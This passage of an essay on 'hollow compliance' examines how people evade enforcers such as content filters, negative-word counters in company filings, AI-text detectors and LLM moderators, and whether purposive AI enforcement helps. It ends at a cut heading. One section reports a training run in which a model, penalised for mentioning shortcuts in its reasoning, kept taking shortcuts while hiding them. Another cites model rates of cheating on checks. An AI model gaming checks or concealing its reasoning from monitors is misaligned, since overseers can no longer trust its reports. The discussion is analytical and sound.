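Meta's experience gives some idea of the drawbacks of interpreting rules broadly, because the company deliberately narrowed its own interpretation. In January 2025, it estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. It said its automated systems would stop searching for less serious violations, wait for users to report them, and require higher confidence before removing a post. It also relaxed some of its policies.

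Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to about 0.09 percent. Meta attributed the increase partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes. Because the company changed several things at once and measured the results itself, we can't tell from these figures how much of the change came from reading the rules more narrowly. The figures are consistent with Milli and colleagues' theorem, which suggests that protecting lawful users means missing more violations.

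Meta's figures on mistaken removals leave out people who never posted. Self-censorship is much harder to count than wrongful removal because an unwritten post leaves no record, though altered words do. The creators in Zhao's study applied an advertising law to film plots, which suggests that people extend a broad or uncertain ban well beyond its text. But they still told the stories, so their captions are a better measure of how cautiously people choose words than of how often they decide not to post.

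The 2024 campaign in China puts even that cautious kind of speech at risk. One Chinese academic told the Guardian, according to the Taipei Times, that colleagues worried about government policy shared links to allegorical poems or historical references instead of discussing it openly. A poem may be a safe substitute when only particular criticisms are banned, but if the authorities also punish obscure expression, the academics have to find references that look less like hints or stop sending them.

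## Hollow compliance

An operator who has an enforcer interpret a rule narrowly to protect innocent people may end up with hollow compliance, in which the enforcer records few violations but people's conduct does not serve the rule's purpose. Operators can't detect this from the violation count alone, because a filter flags fewer posts both when people stop breaking the rule and when they learn to evade the filter.

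### How to detect it

Detecting hollow compliance requires a second measure that tracks the norm's purpose and doesn't depend on the enforcer. Suppose the platform that bans drug sales flagged 1,000 adverts in January and 200 in December, and investigators posing as buyers found 500 active sellers in January. If they found about 500 again in December, that would suggest sellers had learned to avoid being flagged rather than stopped selling.

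| Outcome | Adverts flagged in December | Sellers found in December |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 200 | 100 |
| Partial success | 200 | 350 |
| Hollow compliance | 200 | 500 |
| Backfire | 200 | 600 |

In a partial success, some conduct really improves, but by less than the record suggests. If recorded violations fall by a proportion *r* and the independent measure falls by *p*, the hollow part of the recorded improvement is roughly

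1 − *p*/*r*.

With 350 sellers left, *r* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.3, so about five-eighths of the improvement is hollow.

Speed cameras are a partial success. Their records exaggerate how much driving has changed, but Tang measured a fall in accidents and deaths that drivers can't produce just by appearing to comply.

An independent measure must be able to detect violations that the enforcer misses. As with random checks, running the same filter again isn't enough, and a reviewer who doesn't know the dealers' code would miss the same adverts as the filter. Meta's prevalence figures avoid part of this problem because they include posts that its systems left up.

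Nobody should be able to gain by manipulating the measure, either. If the platform closed every account that replied to a test buyer, sellers would learn to spot test buyers, and Goodhart's law would apply to the new measure too. The number of sellers can also change for other reasons, such as the arrest of a big supplier, so the investigators should compare the platform with a similar one that has no filter.

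A gap between the record and the independent measure is a sign of hollow compliance if it widens as people learn how the enforcer works. If a filter has always missed half of all drug adverts, the gap shows only that the filter is inaccurate.

### Company reports and a list of negative words

American public companies have to file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Many investors use software to read them, and some of it counts negative words as a sign of bad news. This software doesn't enforce a rule, but investors may sell a company's shares if the software rates its report badly, so the company has a reason to learn how the ratings work.

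In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial documents. Researchers had relied on a Harvard dictionary designed for general English. Nearly three-quarters of the words it treats as negative, such as "liability", usually aren't negative in a financial report. The new list became a standard tool for software that analyses company reports.

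Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, used its publication to test whether companies write for machines. They analysed 324,607 reports from 2004 to 2016. For each one, they used downloads of the company's reports over roughly the previous year to estimate how many machine readers the company could expect. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day. By this measure, machine downloads grew from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, rising from 39 to 78 percent of all downloads.

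The study compares how often companies with many machine readers and companies with few used words from each list, before and after the new list was published in 2011. If companies had become more cheerful, they would have used fewer negative words from both lists. Companies writing for software should have avoided the words on the new list, only after its publication, and mainly where they expected many machine readers.

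Cao and colleagues found the second pattern. The two groups of companies followed similar trends until 2011 and then diverged. After 2011, a one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine downloads (a typical difference between companies) was associated with a further drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the share of words from the new list. In a 20,000-word report, that is about 20 fewer negative words, compared with an average of 325. Companies with many machine readers showed no such change in their use of words from the Harvard list.

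The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, because finance papers often take years to appear in print and companies had no other obvious reason to drop these words in 2011. The paper had been online since 2009, but other researchers had cited it only 10 times before 2011, compared with 243 times by 2013.

Cao and colleagues also list the words that companies cut most, including "restructuring", "restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "alleged". This evidence is weaker because it compares all reports from 2004–2010 with all reports from 2012–2016. The earlier period includes the 2008 financial crisis, when companies had more declines and restructurings to report.

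The design can show that companies changed their wording for machines, but not whether their reports became less honest. A company that replaces "sales declined" with "sales were lower than last year" avoids a listed word and tells a human reader the same thing. Another company might leave out an embarrassing inquiry. Both changes reduce the count of listed words. Cao and colleagues expected companies to manage their tone without being explicitly dishonest, but they based this on earlier research on human readers and didn't test it.

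Some of the changes may not have been harmless. In the abstract of a later version, Cao reports a stronger effect among companies that needed outside finance and among those at lower risk of litigation. If companies had only swapped words for exact synonyms, the risk of a lawsuit should hardly have mattered. Some companies may have thought a court could find the new wording misleading. In that version, Cao also treats the 2018 arrival of BERT, a language model that takes a word's context into account, as a second event that supports the same explanation.

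A more direct test would be whether negative words still predict trouble. Suppose that before 2011, companies with the most negative reports were twice as likely as others to face a lawsuit within a year. If that difference later disappeared among companies with many machine readers, but the number of lawsuits stayed the same, their calmer reports would be hollow.

Companies that expected more machine downloads also made their tables and numbers easier for software to extract, which probably helped readers. Cao and colleagues call this "innocuous or even welcome". It isn't gaming, because clearer labels and formatting don't change the figures.

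### Detectors of AI-written text

Schools and academic conferences use detectors to discourage people from letting AI do their writing, or to keep up the quality of what they receive. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, model how writers respond. The detector measures one trait, such as how often a text uses words like "delve", and flags the text if the trait exceeds a threshold. An AI draft has more of the trait than the writer's own draft. The writer decides how much of the work to give to the AI and how much to edit the result, and chooses whatever gives the highest value of

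quality − penalty if flagged − effort of writing − effort of editing.

Quality also depends on things the detector doesn't measure, such as how interesting the arguments are.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a detector never increases the trait it measures. Writers above the threshold either accept the penalty and have no reason to change their text, or change it enough to get below the threshold. Writers already below it can keep writing as before. The detector will therefore seem to work if the school looks only at stock phrases.

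But a detector can also lead some writers to use AI more. Suppose it flags any essay that contains a stock phrase. A student can write her essay herself or have an AI write it, and for simplicity both take the same effort. Each stock phrase lowers the essay's quality by 2 points. Going through the essay to edit it takes her 5 points of effort, plus 1 for each phrase she removes.

| | Own draft | AI draft |
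|---|---|---|
| Value of the arguments | 20 | 24 |
| Stock phrases | 1 | 4 |
| Quality without editing | 18 | 16 |
| Effort of removing every phrase | 6 | 9 |
| Value to the student after editing | 14 | 15 |

Without a detector, she writes the essay herself, because her own draft is worth 18 points to her, the AI draft is worth 16, and editing either would lower her total. With a detector and a penalty of more than 3 points, she has to edit whichever draft she uses, and the AI draft becomes the better choice. She then uses AI for the whole essay, and the detector doesn't flag it.

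The AI's arguments are worth 4 points more than hers. That is less than the 6 points of quality that its three extra phrases take away, but more than the 3 points of extra effort needed to remove them. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove in their first theorem that a detector will lead some possible writer to use more AI if the penalty is high enough and the effort of removing extra phrases is less than the quality those phrases would take away. Their second theorem is that no writer will do so unless a very similar condition holds. The two conditions are identical when every extra phrase lowers quality by the same amount.

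A harsher penalty doesn't help, because a student who edits her essay avoids it. In the example, a penalty of 400 points has the same effect as a penalty of 4.

The theorems also give three cases in which a detector can't increase AI use. The first is when writers can't evade the detector by editing, though Jagadeesan and colleagues say they can evade current detectors this way. The second is when the detector looks for something good, such as polish, because removing it makes the text worse. The third is when the last phrase is at least as hard to remove from a text that began with many as from one that began with few. The example doesn't meet this third condition, because removing the last phrase takes 6 points of effort in the student's own draft but only 1 in the AI's, which she has already gone through to remove the others.

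Whether the student's compliance is hollow depends on what the rule is for. Her essay improved from 18 to 24, so a teacher who wanted better essays has succeeded, but one who wanted her to practise writing has failed completely, and the detector's report is the same in both cases.

A detector can also make the work worse. Suppose a second student's own draft is the same as hers, but his AI draft has arguments worth 30. With four stock phrases, the AI draft has a quality of 22, so he uses it when there is no detector. The school then introduces a detector that allows one stock phrase, and each phrase takes him 4 points of effort to remove. Removing three would leave him with 16 after subtracting the effort, so he writes the essay himself and gets 18. He uses fewer stock phrases and less AI, as the school wanted, but his essay is 4 points worse. Jagadeesan and colleagues' third theorem shows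 that a detector can lower quality this way even when it can't increase AI use, if editing takes enough effort. A detector that penalises polish can lower quality more directly, because writers can add typing errors to pass.

These theorems prove that such writers can exist, but not that they are common. For other writers in the model, a detector improves quality or changes nothing. The model also assumes that people know exactly what triggers the detector, and that editing an AI draft is as hard as editing one's own. Ailsa Ostovitz rewrites sentences in her own essays because detectors flag them, so honest students do sometimes have to do this editing. But her case doesn't show that the extra work drives students to use AI.

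Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for evidence in abstracts of computer science papers on the preprint site arXiv. The model predicts that a trait typical of AI writing will become more common when people start using AI and less common when others start looking for it. The researchers sampled 3,000 abstracts a month from 2013 to 2025 and divided most of the period into nine overlapping three-year windows. In each window, they picked the 100 words whose frequency changed most unexpectedly between the first and second years. A language model then sorted these into words about a topic and words that reflect style.

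Many more style words rose and then fell in use between October 2022 and September 2025 than in any earlier window, while the number of topic words that did so changed much less. This would fit authors dropping words that readers had come to associate with AI. But newer language models may also use those words less often, and Jagadeesan and colleagues don't claim to have separated the two explanations. The abstracts are evidence only about word choice, so finding out whether authors relied on AI less, or wrote better papers, would take a different measure.

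### A penalty on a model's written reasoning

A record can also fail to match what it stands for when the norm-subject is software. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's safety work on one of its language models. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well on a task without doing it properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

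Over the run, the model's reasoning used terms related to shortcuts 61 percent less often. But features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 percent more common, according to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that set the penalty, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

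Google could detect the change because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. In a passage Zvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids using the output of its reasoning monitors to train models, so that the reasoning remains useful for finding misconduct. The drug platform would take the same precaution by not closing accounts that reply to test buyers.

Models vary widely in how often they pass a check without doing the task. The security company Gray Swan tested this in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to more than 10 percent for several other models, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

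### What outward compliance is worth

One might defend a rule even if much of the compliance with it is only outward, because evasion takes effort. A drug dealer who has to write in code loses customers who don't understand it, and a company that wants to keep debts out of its accounts has to pay lawyers and find a cooperative bank. Suppose the amounts that 100 dealers could earn from posting are spread evenly between 0 and 10 units, and writing in code reduces each dealer's earnings by 2 units. About 20 dealers will give up because they would have earned less than 2 units to begin with.

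This is a real benefit, but the independent measure would show it, since test buyers would find 80 sellers instead of 100. The argument therefore applies to partial success, not to compliance that is entirely hollow. It also weakens as the cost of evasion falls. If a chatbot does the rewording and the cost drops to 0.5, only about five dealers will give up. The benefit also has to outweigh the social burden on lawful users.

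Company reports give the argument some support. Companies at greater risk of lawsuits did less to manage their tone, so the threat of punishment does seem to discourage the practice. But that threat comes from the courts, which can punish a misleading report. The software that counts negative words doesn't penalize a company for avoiding them.

A second defence is that outward compliance keeps a public standard in view. The seventeenth-century French writer La Rochefoucauld called hypocrisy a tribute that vice pays to virtue. People who hide a violation at least acknowledge the rule. Newcomers who see no open drug adverts are also less likely to conclude that dealing is normal on the platform. And when a company publicly claims to follow a rule, its critics can hold it to that claim.

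Hiding a violation can serve part of the norm's purpose. A ban on racist abuse may be meant both to spare people from reading it and to stop extremists from recruiting. If commenters switch to symbols that most readers don't recognise, fewer people will see abuse they understand, but extremists can still find one another. Compliance is then partly real for the first purpose but hollow for the second, so an operator needs to measure each separately.

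The drawback is that people may mistake the public standard for actual behavior. If the platform's managers believe that an 80 percent drop in flagged adverts means an 80 percent drop in drug dealing, they may move staff to other work. If the violations had stayed in the open, the managers could at least have seen how large the problem was. Similarly, the penalty in Google's training run removed many of the remarks that a reader could have used to spot a shortcut.

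Outward compliance is most valuable when the visible violation is itself harmful, as with a slur that its target would read, and least valuable when people rely on appearances to learn the facts. A school that wants to know whether its students can write will learn more from an hour of supervised writing than from a clean detector report, and the report does harm if the school skips that hour because of it.

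## Whether reading for purpose avoids both outcomes

Broadening an enforcer's criteria burdens people who comply, and leaving the criteria alone can let compliance turn hollow. Language models might offer a way to avoid both, because they can take a norm's purpose into account. The argument goes like this:

1. People evade an enforcer by exploiting differences between a norm's letter and its purpose.
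2. Until recently, only people could judge conduct by a norm's purpose, so an operator with millions of cases had to rely on rules. Language models can now judge by purpose in every case.
3. An enforcer that judges by purpose will catch conduct that defeats the purpose, however people word or structure it, and will pass conduct that serves it.

If all this is true, an enforcer that reads for purpose will leave up the nurse's warning about fentanyl and remove "got the blues in" without anyone having to add "blues" to a list.

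Legal scholars have made similar arguments about computers in general. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* cites Montana, which once replaced its speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The article argues that standards like this become less uncertain as computers get better at predicting how the law will apply.

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) predicted that lawmakers would state only a goal, and that machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, for all possible situations. Whenever someone faced a legal choice, the machine would send them the right one. A driver might see "72 km/h" on the dashboard on a dry morning and "48 km/h" on the same road in fog. A micro-directive is as clear as a rule and fits the circumstances as well as a standard does, so Casey and Niblett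 expected the trade-off between rules and standards to disappear.

Micro-directives would also answer the main objection to general anti-avoidance rules, that people can't know in advance what those rules cover. A firm that planned to pay bonuses in wine would learn before it bought the wine that it would owe national insurance. Its lawyers would have no list of taxable assets to search for gaps, because the directive would come from the law's goal. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) suggests that AI could drastically expand the types of law that machines enforce.

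### Evasion that doesn't depend on wording

The first premise is true of the firm that pays in wine, but not of the driver who slows down for a camera. Both the letter and the purpose of the speed limit forbid her to drive at 80 km/h away from the camera. She relies on what the enforcer can't detect, as do a taxpayer who invents expenses and a student who hands in a chatbot's essay.

A better understanding of a rule's purpose doesn't supply the facts needed to apply it. If someone told a language model that station benches are for travellers, it would probably excuse Fuller's dozing passenger and fine the man with the blanket. But if the second man left his blanket at home, bought the cheapest ticket and sat upright, the model would need evidence of whether he meant to catch a train. The more closely a micro-directive fits each case, the more information the machine needs about the person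 who receives it, so getting those facts would take a great deal of surveillance.

### Disputed purposes

An enforcer can't apply a purpose until someone has decided what it is. An electric delivery van in Fuller's park is quiet but can still run someone over, so whether the ban should cover it depends on whether the purpose is quiet or safety.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how an American judge, Kevin Newsom, used ChatGPT to test the meaning of words such as "landscaping". Using a model this way assumes that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Critics have mostly attacked the second assumption, but the first is just as doubtful when people dispute what a word means. Lawmakers sometimes agree on a text because each of them can read a different purpose into it.

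Micro-directives would force lawmakers to decide how much risk a minute of travel time is worth, because a program designed only to minimise road deaths would set every speed limit at zero. The resulting formula would become the new letter of the law, and people could fit their conduct to it. If it counted crashes and journey times but not noise, a haulage firm could send its loudest lorries out at night, when the roads are empty and the limits would be higher.

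### How far models agree

In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), language models rated whether conduct in short stories broke a rule. Both the rule's text and its purpose affected the ratings, even in the cheaper, faster models that are likely to handle large volumes. The wording of the prompt and the labels on the rating scale also shifted the ratings, but not enough to hide the effect of purpose.

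Two models that consider purpose can still reach different verdicts. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models the document in which OpenAI sets out how its own models should behave, and asked them whether particular responses complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed about 70 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which researchers usually allow for by calculating

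*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two judges agree on 70 percent of cases and chance alone would produce 50 percent, *κ* is 0.4. On a version of this measure for more than two judges, the three models scored 0.42. The cases were deliberately hard, because each forced a choice between two legitimate values. But Zhang and colleagues found that much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the document's principles, and those are the cases where a purposive enforcer is supposed to help.

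People may do no better than models. In *SpecEval* (2025), three people rated 60 responses against the same OpenAI document, and each agreed with the model judges, on average, at least as well as with the other raters. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared people and models on 14 questions about tendencies in legal philosophy. On the two questions that divided people most, pairs of people agreed 51 and 53 percent of the time, and models agreed with people about as often.

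Models can also agree with one another where people don't. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and 26 models marked essays from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules were open to interpretation, two examiners took one view and the third took another, and both views were coherent. None of the models took the minority view, regardless of capability. An operator who saw all 26 models agree might wrongly conclude that the rule was clear.

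Most models also seem to lean towards broad readings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared models' judgments without instructions to their judgments when told to read a rule broadly or narrowly. By default, most were closer to the broad reading, although this depended on the rule. For example, they always read "minimize existential risks for humanity" broadly, but mostly favoured a narrower reading of a rule against offending non-Western traditions. An operator who tells a model to follow a rule's purpose without saying how far to take it may therefore broaden the rule unintentionally.

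### Catching more and flagging more

The best recent evidence on moderation comes from Bluesky, a social media platform whose posts and moderation labels are public. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models Bluesky's policy, including the reasons behind it and detailed rules for applying it. They also labelled 1,000 random posts by hand and judged that 2.7 percent broke the policy. The table applies each system's measured accuracy to 1,000 posts containing 27 violations.

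| System | Violations caught | Lawful posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 | 18 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 | 16 | 35 |

Gemini 3.5 caught far more than Bluesky's system, which combines software with human moderators, but almost half of Gemini's flags were wrong. None of the models in the table flagged any posts in a separate set of 1,000 from verified news outlets, universities and similar organisations, so the false alarms seem to fall on ordinary users. Specialised safety models did worse. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to detect unsafe chatbot requests and replies, flagged 15 percent of the organisations' posts under its own categories and 4 percent under Bluesky's policy.

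The claim about scale holds up well. Gemma 4, which anyone can download, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025. At that rate, just over 50 copies of their set-up, running continuously, could have checked every post over the same period.

The models also did well on unlabelled posts that resembled ones Bluesky had already labelled. The researchers judged that 35 percent of these posts broke the policy. Gemini 3.5 caught 87 percent of the violations, and 80 percent of its flags were correct. But Majumdar and colleagues didn't choose posts for their coded language. Coded language is a harder test, because a model may interpret a ban on drug sales according to its purpose and still fail to identify "blues" as pills. In the test by Fillies and colleagues, four code words were enough to get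 80 percent of the false statements past GPT-4o mini, an older model.

Even a familiar word can be hard to judge if its meaning depends on who uses it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed, so the same word can be an insult or an expression of pride. They compared each system's decisions with the majority view of annotators from those communities. Overall agreement (*κ*) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the n-word it was near zero or negative for almost every system. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots. Newer models may do better.

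Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. Some models improved and others got worse, but all the models that gave reasons began to use the definitions' vocabulary, whatever they decided. An operator who read only those reasons could easily think the models were applying the distinction. When the researchers told ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, that reclaimed language was allowed, its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 13 percentage points for reclaimed uses and 6 points for insults. It made fewer mistakes overall but became more lenient towards both, much as if someone had moved its threshold.

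### Learning a purposive reading

People can learn how an enforcer applies a rule's purpose by watching its decisions, as British companies did with the standard of "central management and control". With language models, people can also learn which style of presentation gets a favorable decision.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured how much style affects AI reviews of scientific papers. They chose 60 papers at random from those under review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had AI reviewers score each from 1 to 10. They gave a language model each paper's source file and AI review, and had it rewrite the paper without new experiments or human supervision. They tested all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models.

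Rewriting raised the score by 0.45 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. It cost about 25 cents a paper. The models mostly changed the style, adding cautious words such as "may" and "suggests" and emphatic ones such as "robust". Some edits went beyond style, but most of these added interpretations that the paper's results didn't support. This looks like gaming, but the evidence comes from an analysis of the edits, so part of the gain could still reflect clearer writing.

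An author who does this breaks no rule. Conferences ban hidden instructions to AI reviewers, but they generally let authors use a language model to improve their prose. The rewritten papers also became 6.5 percent more alike on a measure of textual similarity. If the practice spread, authors with sound papers might feel they had to adopt the same style to keep up.

Human reviewers have biases too, but Baumann and colleagues argue that these differ between reviewers, so a trick that works on one may fail on another. AI reviewers have more in common. Their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores. Rewriting raised more scores than it lowered for all three reviewing models.

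Presentation doesn't always matter. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran had GPT-4o decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Precedent strongly affected its decision, but a more sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. According to *Speaking of Language* (2026), the most advanced models are less sensitive than smaller ones to the phrasing of questions about legal meaning, although they still sometimes give an implausible answer when made to choose between two options.

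Some models don't give the same answer each time they are asked the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models of the time 500 hard questions from real cases, using the setting that makes their output as predictable as possible. When they repeated a question word for word, the models sometimes gave different answers about which side should win. This instability makes it harder to learn how a model interprets a rule, but it also gives an evader a reason to try again. If a model passes a borderline post one time in five, and each attempt is independent, someone who submits it five times has a 67 percent chance of getting it through.

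### Remedies that don't need a better reader

An operator can narrow a norm. If the drug platform stopped banning posts that encourage drug use and banned only offers to supply drugs, "if you use, don't use alone" would no longer be a borderline case. The nurse would be safer, but posts that glamorise drugs would stay up and the dealer's coded advert would be no easier to find.

An operator can also keep the norm and spell out its limits. Majumdar and colleagues found that detailed rules about what each label covers and excludes roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, and improved a combined measure of precision and coverage by up to 25 percent. The detailed rules helped every model, while explaining the policy's purpose helped only some. This is a problem for the hopeful argument, because the models gained most from the kind of text that purposive reading was supposed to replace.

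Detailed policies are longer and, where the details are public, give people more wording to exploit. Bluesky's policy runs to about 3,000 words and Meta's to about 26,000. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, each model cited only about half of the 177 rules.

Appeals to a human reviewer can correct an enforcer that punishes lawful conduct, but they don't catch the violations it misses, because a dealer whose advert stays up has no reason to appeal. Reviewing appeals also takes a lot of work. At the rates in the table, Gemini 3.5 would have flagged about 37 million of the 1.14 billion Bluesky posts. If one author in ten appealed and each appeal took five minutes, reviewers would need about 310,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 170 people. Appeals also take up the author's time, which is why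 Tanaya Narendra changed her spelling instead.

People don't always agree on the cases that models decide differently, either. When two researchers on the Bluesky project judged which of two models had made the better decision in cases where the models disagreed, the researchers' own agreement was low (*κ* = 0.27). Baumann and colleagues cite a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, which found that about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. The result of an appeal may therefore depend on who hears it, though an appeal still gives people the chance to explain themselves.

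Operators could save reviewers' time by sending them only the cases on which models disagree. Zhang and colleagues think such disagreements are a good guide to where a norm needs clearer definitions or more examples. But reviewers would then miss any mistake the models share, and in the Thai exam they would never have seen the minority view.

Advance rulings help people who want to comply with a norm but are unsure what it requires. Narendra could ask whether "sex" is acceptable in a subtitle before she uploads the video. Micro-directives would amount to instant, free rulings on everything, which would help a dealer just as much. His software could probe the enforcer with a thousand wordings and post one that it had approved, without risking a sanction.

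An authority can prevent this by charging for rulings, requiring applicants to give their names and all the relevant facts, and refusing to be bound by a ruling if they leave something out. These conditions also deter honest people. A bank with a £1 million bonus scheme would hardly notice a £50 fee, but someone with a 30-second video would probably guess rather than apply for a ruling. The authority could also fix its command in advance and reveal it only after people had acted. People couldn't design their conduct around the command, but they would lose the certainty that made micro-directives attractive.

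Measuring outcomes directly depends least on how anyone interprets a norm. Average-speed cameras do this for driving, but they have to record every passing car, including those whose drivers never speed. A platform can do the equivalent by having people check a random sample of posts. In the Bluesky study, every post in the sample that the platform's system had flagged was a real violation, so the system's record looked perfect until labelling the whole sample by hand showed that it had missed seven out of eight violations.

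Such samples have to be large because violations are rare. If a sample of 1,000 posts contains 27 violations, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.7 and 3.7 percent. To have a good chance of detecting a one-tenth fall in violations, an operator would need to check more than 50,000 posts before the change and as many again after it. If two people each spent a minute on every post, that would take around 3,600 hours of work. A sample also identifies only the few offenders in it, so an operator who wants to stop the rest still needs an enforcer that people can learn to evade.

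## When evasion is legitimate resistance

People can learn to evade most enforcers that an operator can afford to run, and some who do will say they are entitled to. Tanaya Narendra has a good case when she writes "seggs" in a video about sexual health, but a drug dealer who writes "blues" doesn't, even though both have only swapped one word for another.

An argument for people in Narendra's position needs three premises:

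1. The norm, or the way somebody enforces it, has no authority over this person in this matter.
2. The person can't object openly, or would achieve nothing by doing so.
3. The evasion is in proportion to what it protects, and it doesn't wrong anyone else.

If all three premises are true, the evasion is permissible. The first premise is not enough by itself, even though nobody has a duty to obey a norm that has no authority. Evaders usually mislead someone, which needs its own justification, and they may be wrong about the norm. The other two premises limit the damage if they are wrong.

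### Authority

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that subjecting one person's will to another's is justified only if the authority serves the people under it. Under this "service conception", people must act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by deciding for themselves. For example, a patient who wants to recover will usually do better to take the dose her doctor prescribes than to choose her own.

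The result of this test can differ from person to person. Suppose a platform bans posts that are likely to encourage drug use, and its filter judges such posts correctly 80 percent of the time. A teenager who would be right 60 percent of the time does better by accepting the filter's verdicts, but a nurse who has treated overdoses for years and would be right 95 percent of the time does worse by accepting them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz made a similar point about an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority over the safety of drugs.

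Experts must still follow a norm that works only if everybody follows it, so even an excellent driver has to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else. Raz also made an exception for matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. Even if a government could choose better friends for its citizens than they do, it would have no authority to do so, and the same is arguably true of their political opinions.

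Raz's test depends on how good the directives are, whoever made them. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that it therefore misses what makes a democratic authority legitimate. According to *The Limits of Razian Authority*, his objection is that the test gives no grounds for calling a rational, expert dictator illegitimate. This matters for platforms because, as Custers (2023) points out in *The right to break the law*, technology companies, not parliaments, currently decide what counts as hate speech or fake news. If Hershovitz is right, a mediocre tax law may have authority that a good filter lacks, because voters had a say in the law and users had no say in the filter.

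A norm can also have authority even if the system enforcing it does not. The nurse may agree that the platform should ban drug adverts and still have no duty to obey a filter that misclassifies her warning as one.

### Open objection

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave the most widely accepted definition of civil disobedience: a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. Protesters accept the legal consequences to show respect for the legal system as a whole. Rawls had a nearly just society in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, he thought that protesters should address a serious and long-standing injustice, try legal means first, and coordinate with other minorities who have similar grievances.

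The American writer Henry David Thoreau is the classic example of open refusal. For years he refused to pay his poll tax in protest against slavery and the war with Mexico. He went to jail for it in 1846 and defended his refusal in a public lecture two years later. By contrast, a taxpayer who hides income for the same reasons keeps his money without telling anyone why.

Evasion therefore can't be civil disobedience in Rawls's sense, but his requirement assumes that somebody is watching. A protester arrested in front of cameras has an audience, and her trial gives her another. If a filter deletes a post within seconds, hardly anyone sees the offence or the punishment, so the author communicates little by accepting the punishment. The filter may also delete a complaint about it that has to quote the forbidden word. Critics of Rawls make a similar point about advance warning. Anti-nuclear activists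 who announce when they will enter a military base give the authorities time to stop them.

The political scientist James Scott studied people for whom open protest was too dangerous. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), based on two years in a Malaysian rice-farming village, he described foot-dragging, petty theft, feigned ignorance and false compliance as everyday forms of resistance. Farmers there owed an official Islamic tithe on their rice. They under-reported the land they farmed, or handed over grain that was damp or mixed with straw and stones, but they didn't riot or petition against the tithe. This was safer than a protest, whose leader officials could identify, because damp grain might be an accident.

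Scott mainly explained what powerless people do, while the philosopher Candice Delmas argues that they are sometimes right to do it. She uses "uncivil disobedience" for principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, violent or offensive. She thinks the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness, justice and the duty to help people in danger, can also require people to resist it. American citizens who illegally hid Central American asylum-seekers in the 1980s, for example, had to keep the hiding places secret. Chris Bertram, reviewing her book in *a superb new book on the duty of resistance* (Crooked Timber, 2018), says that the standard account of civil disobedience often turns the tactical choices of the American civil rights movement into moral principles.

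Calling an act "uncivil" doesn't settle whether it is right, because the label covers too many kinds of act. Delmas's *Uncivil Disobedience* opens with suffragettes who smashed shop windows and cut telegraph wires, and with hackers who attacked the Tunisian government's websites during the Arab Spring. Edyvane and Kulenovic's *Disruptive Disobedience* proposes a separate category for people who anonymously disrupt institutions, because such acts fit the civil model badly. Most coded language is milder than these acts, since the people who use it want to get a message through without disrupting the institution.

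### Objections to covert evasion

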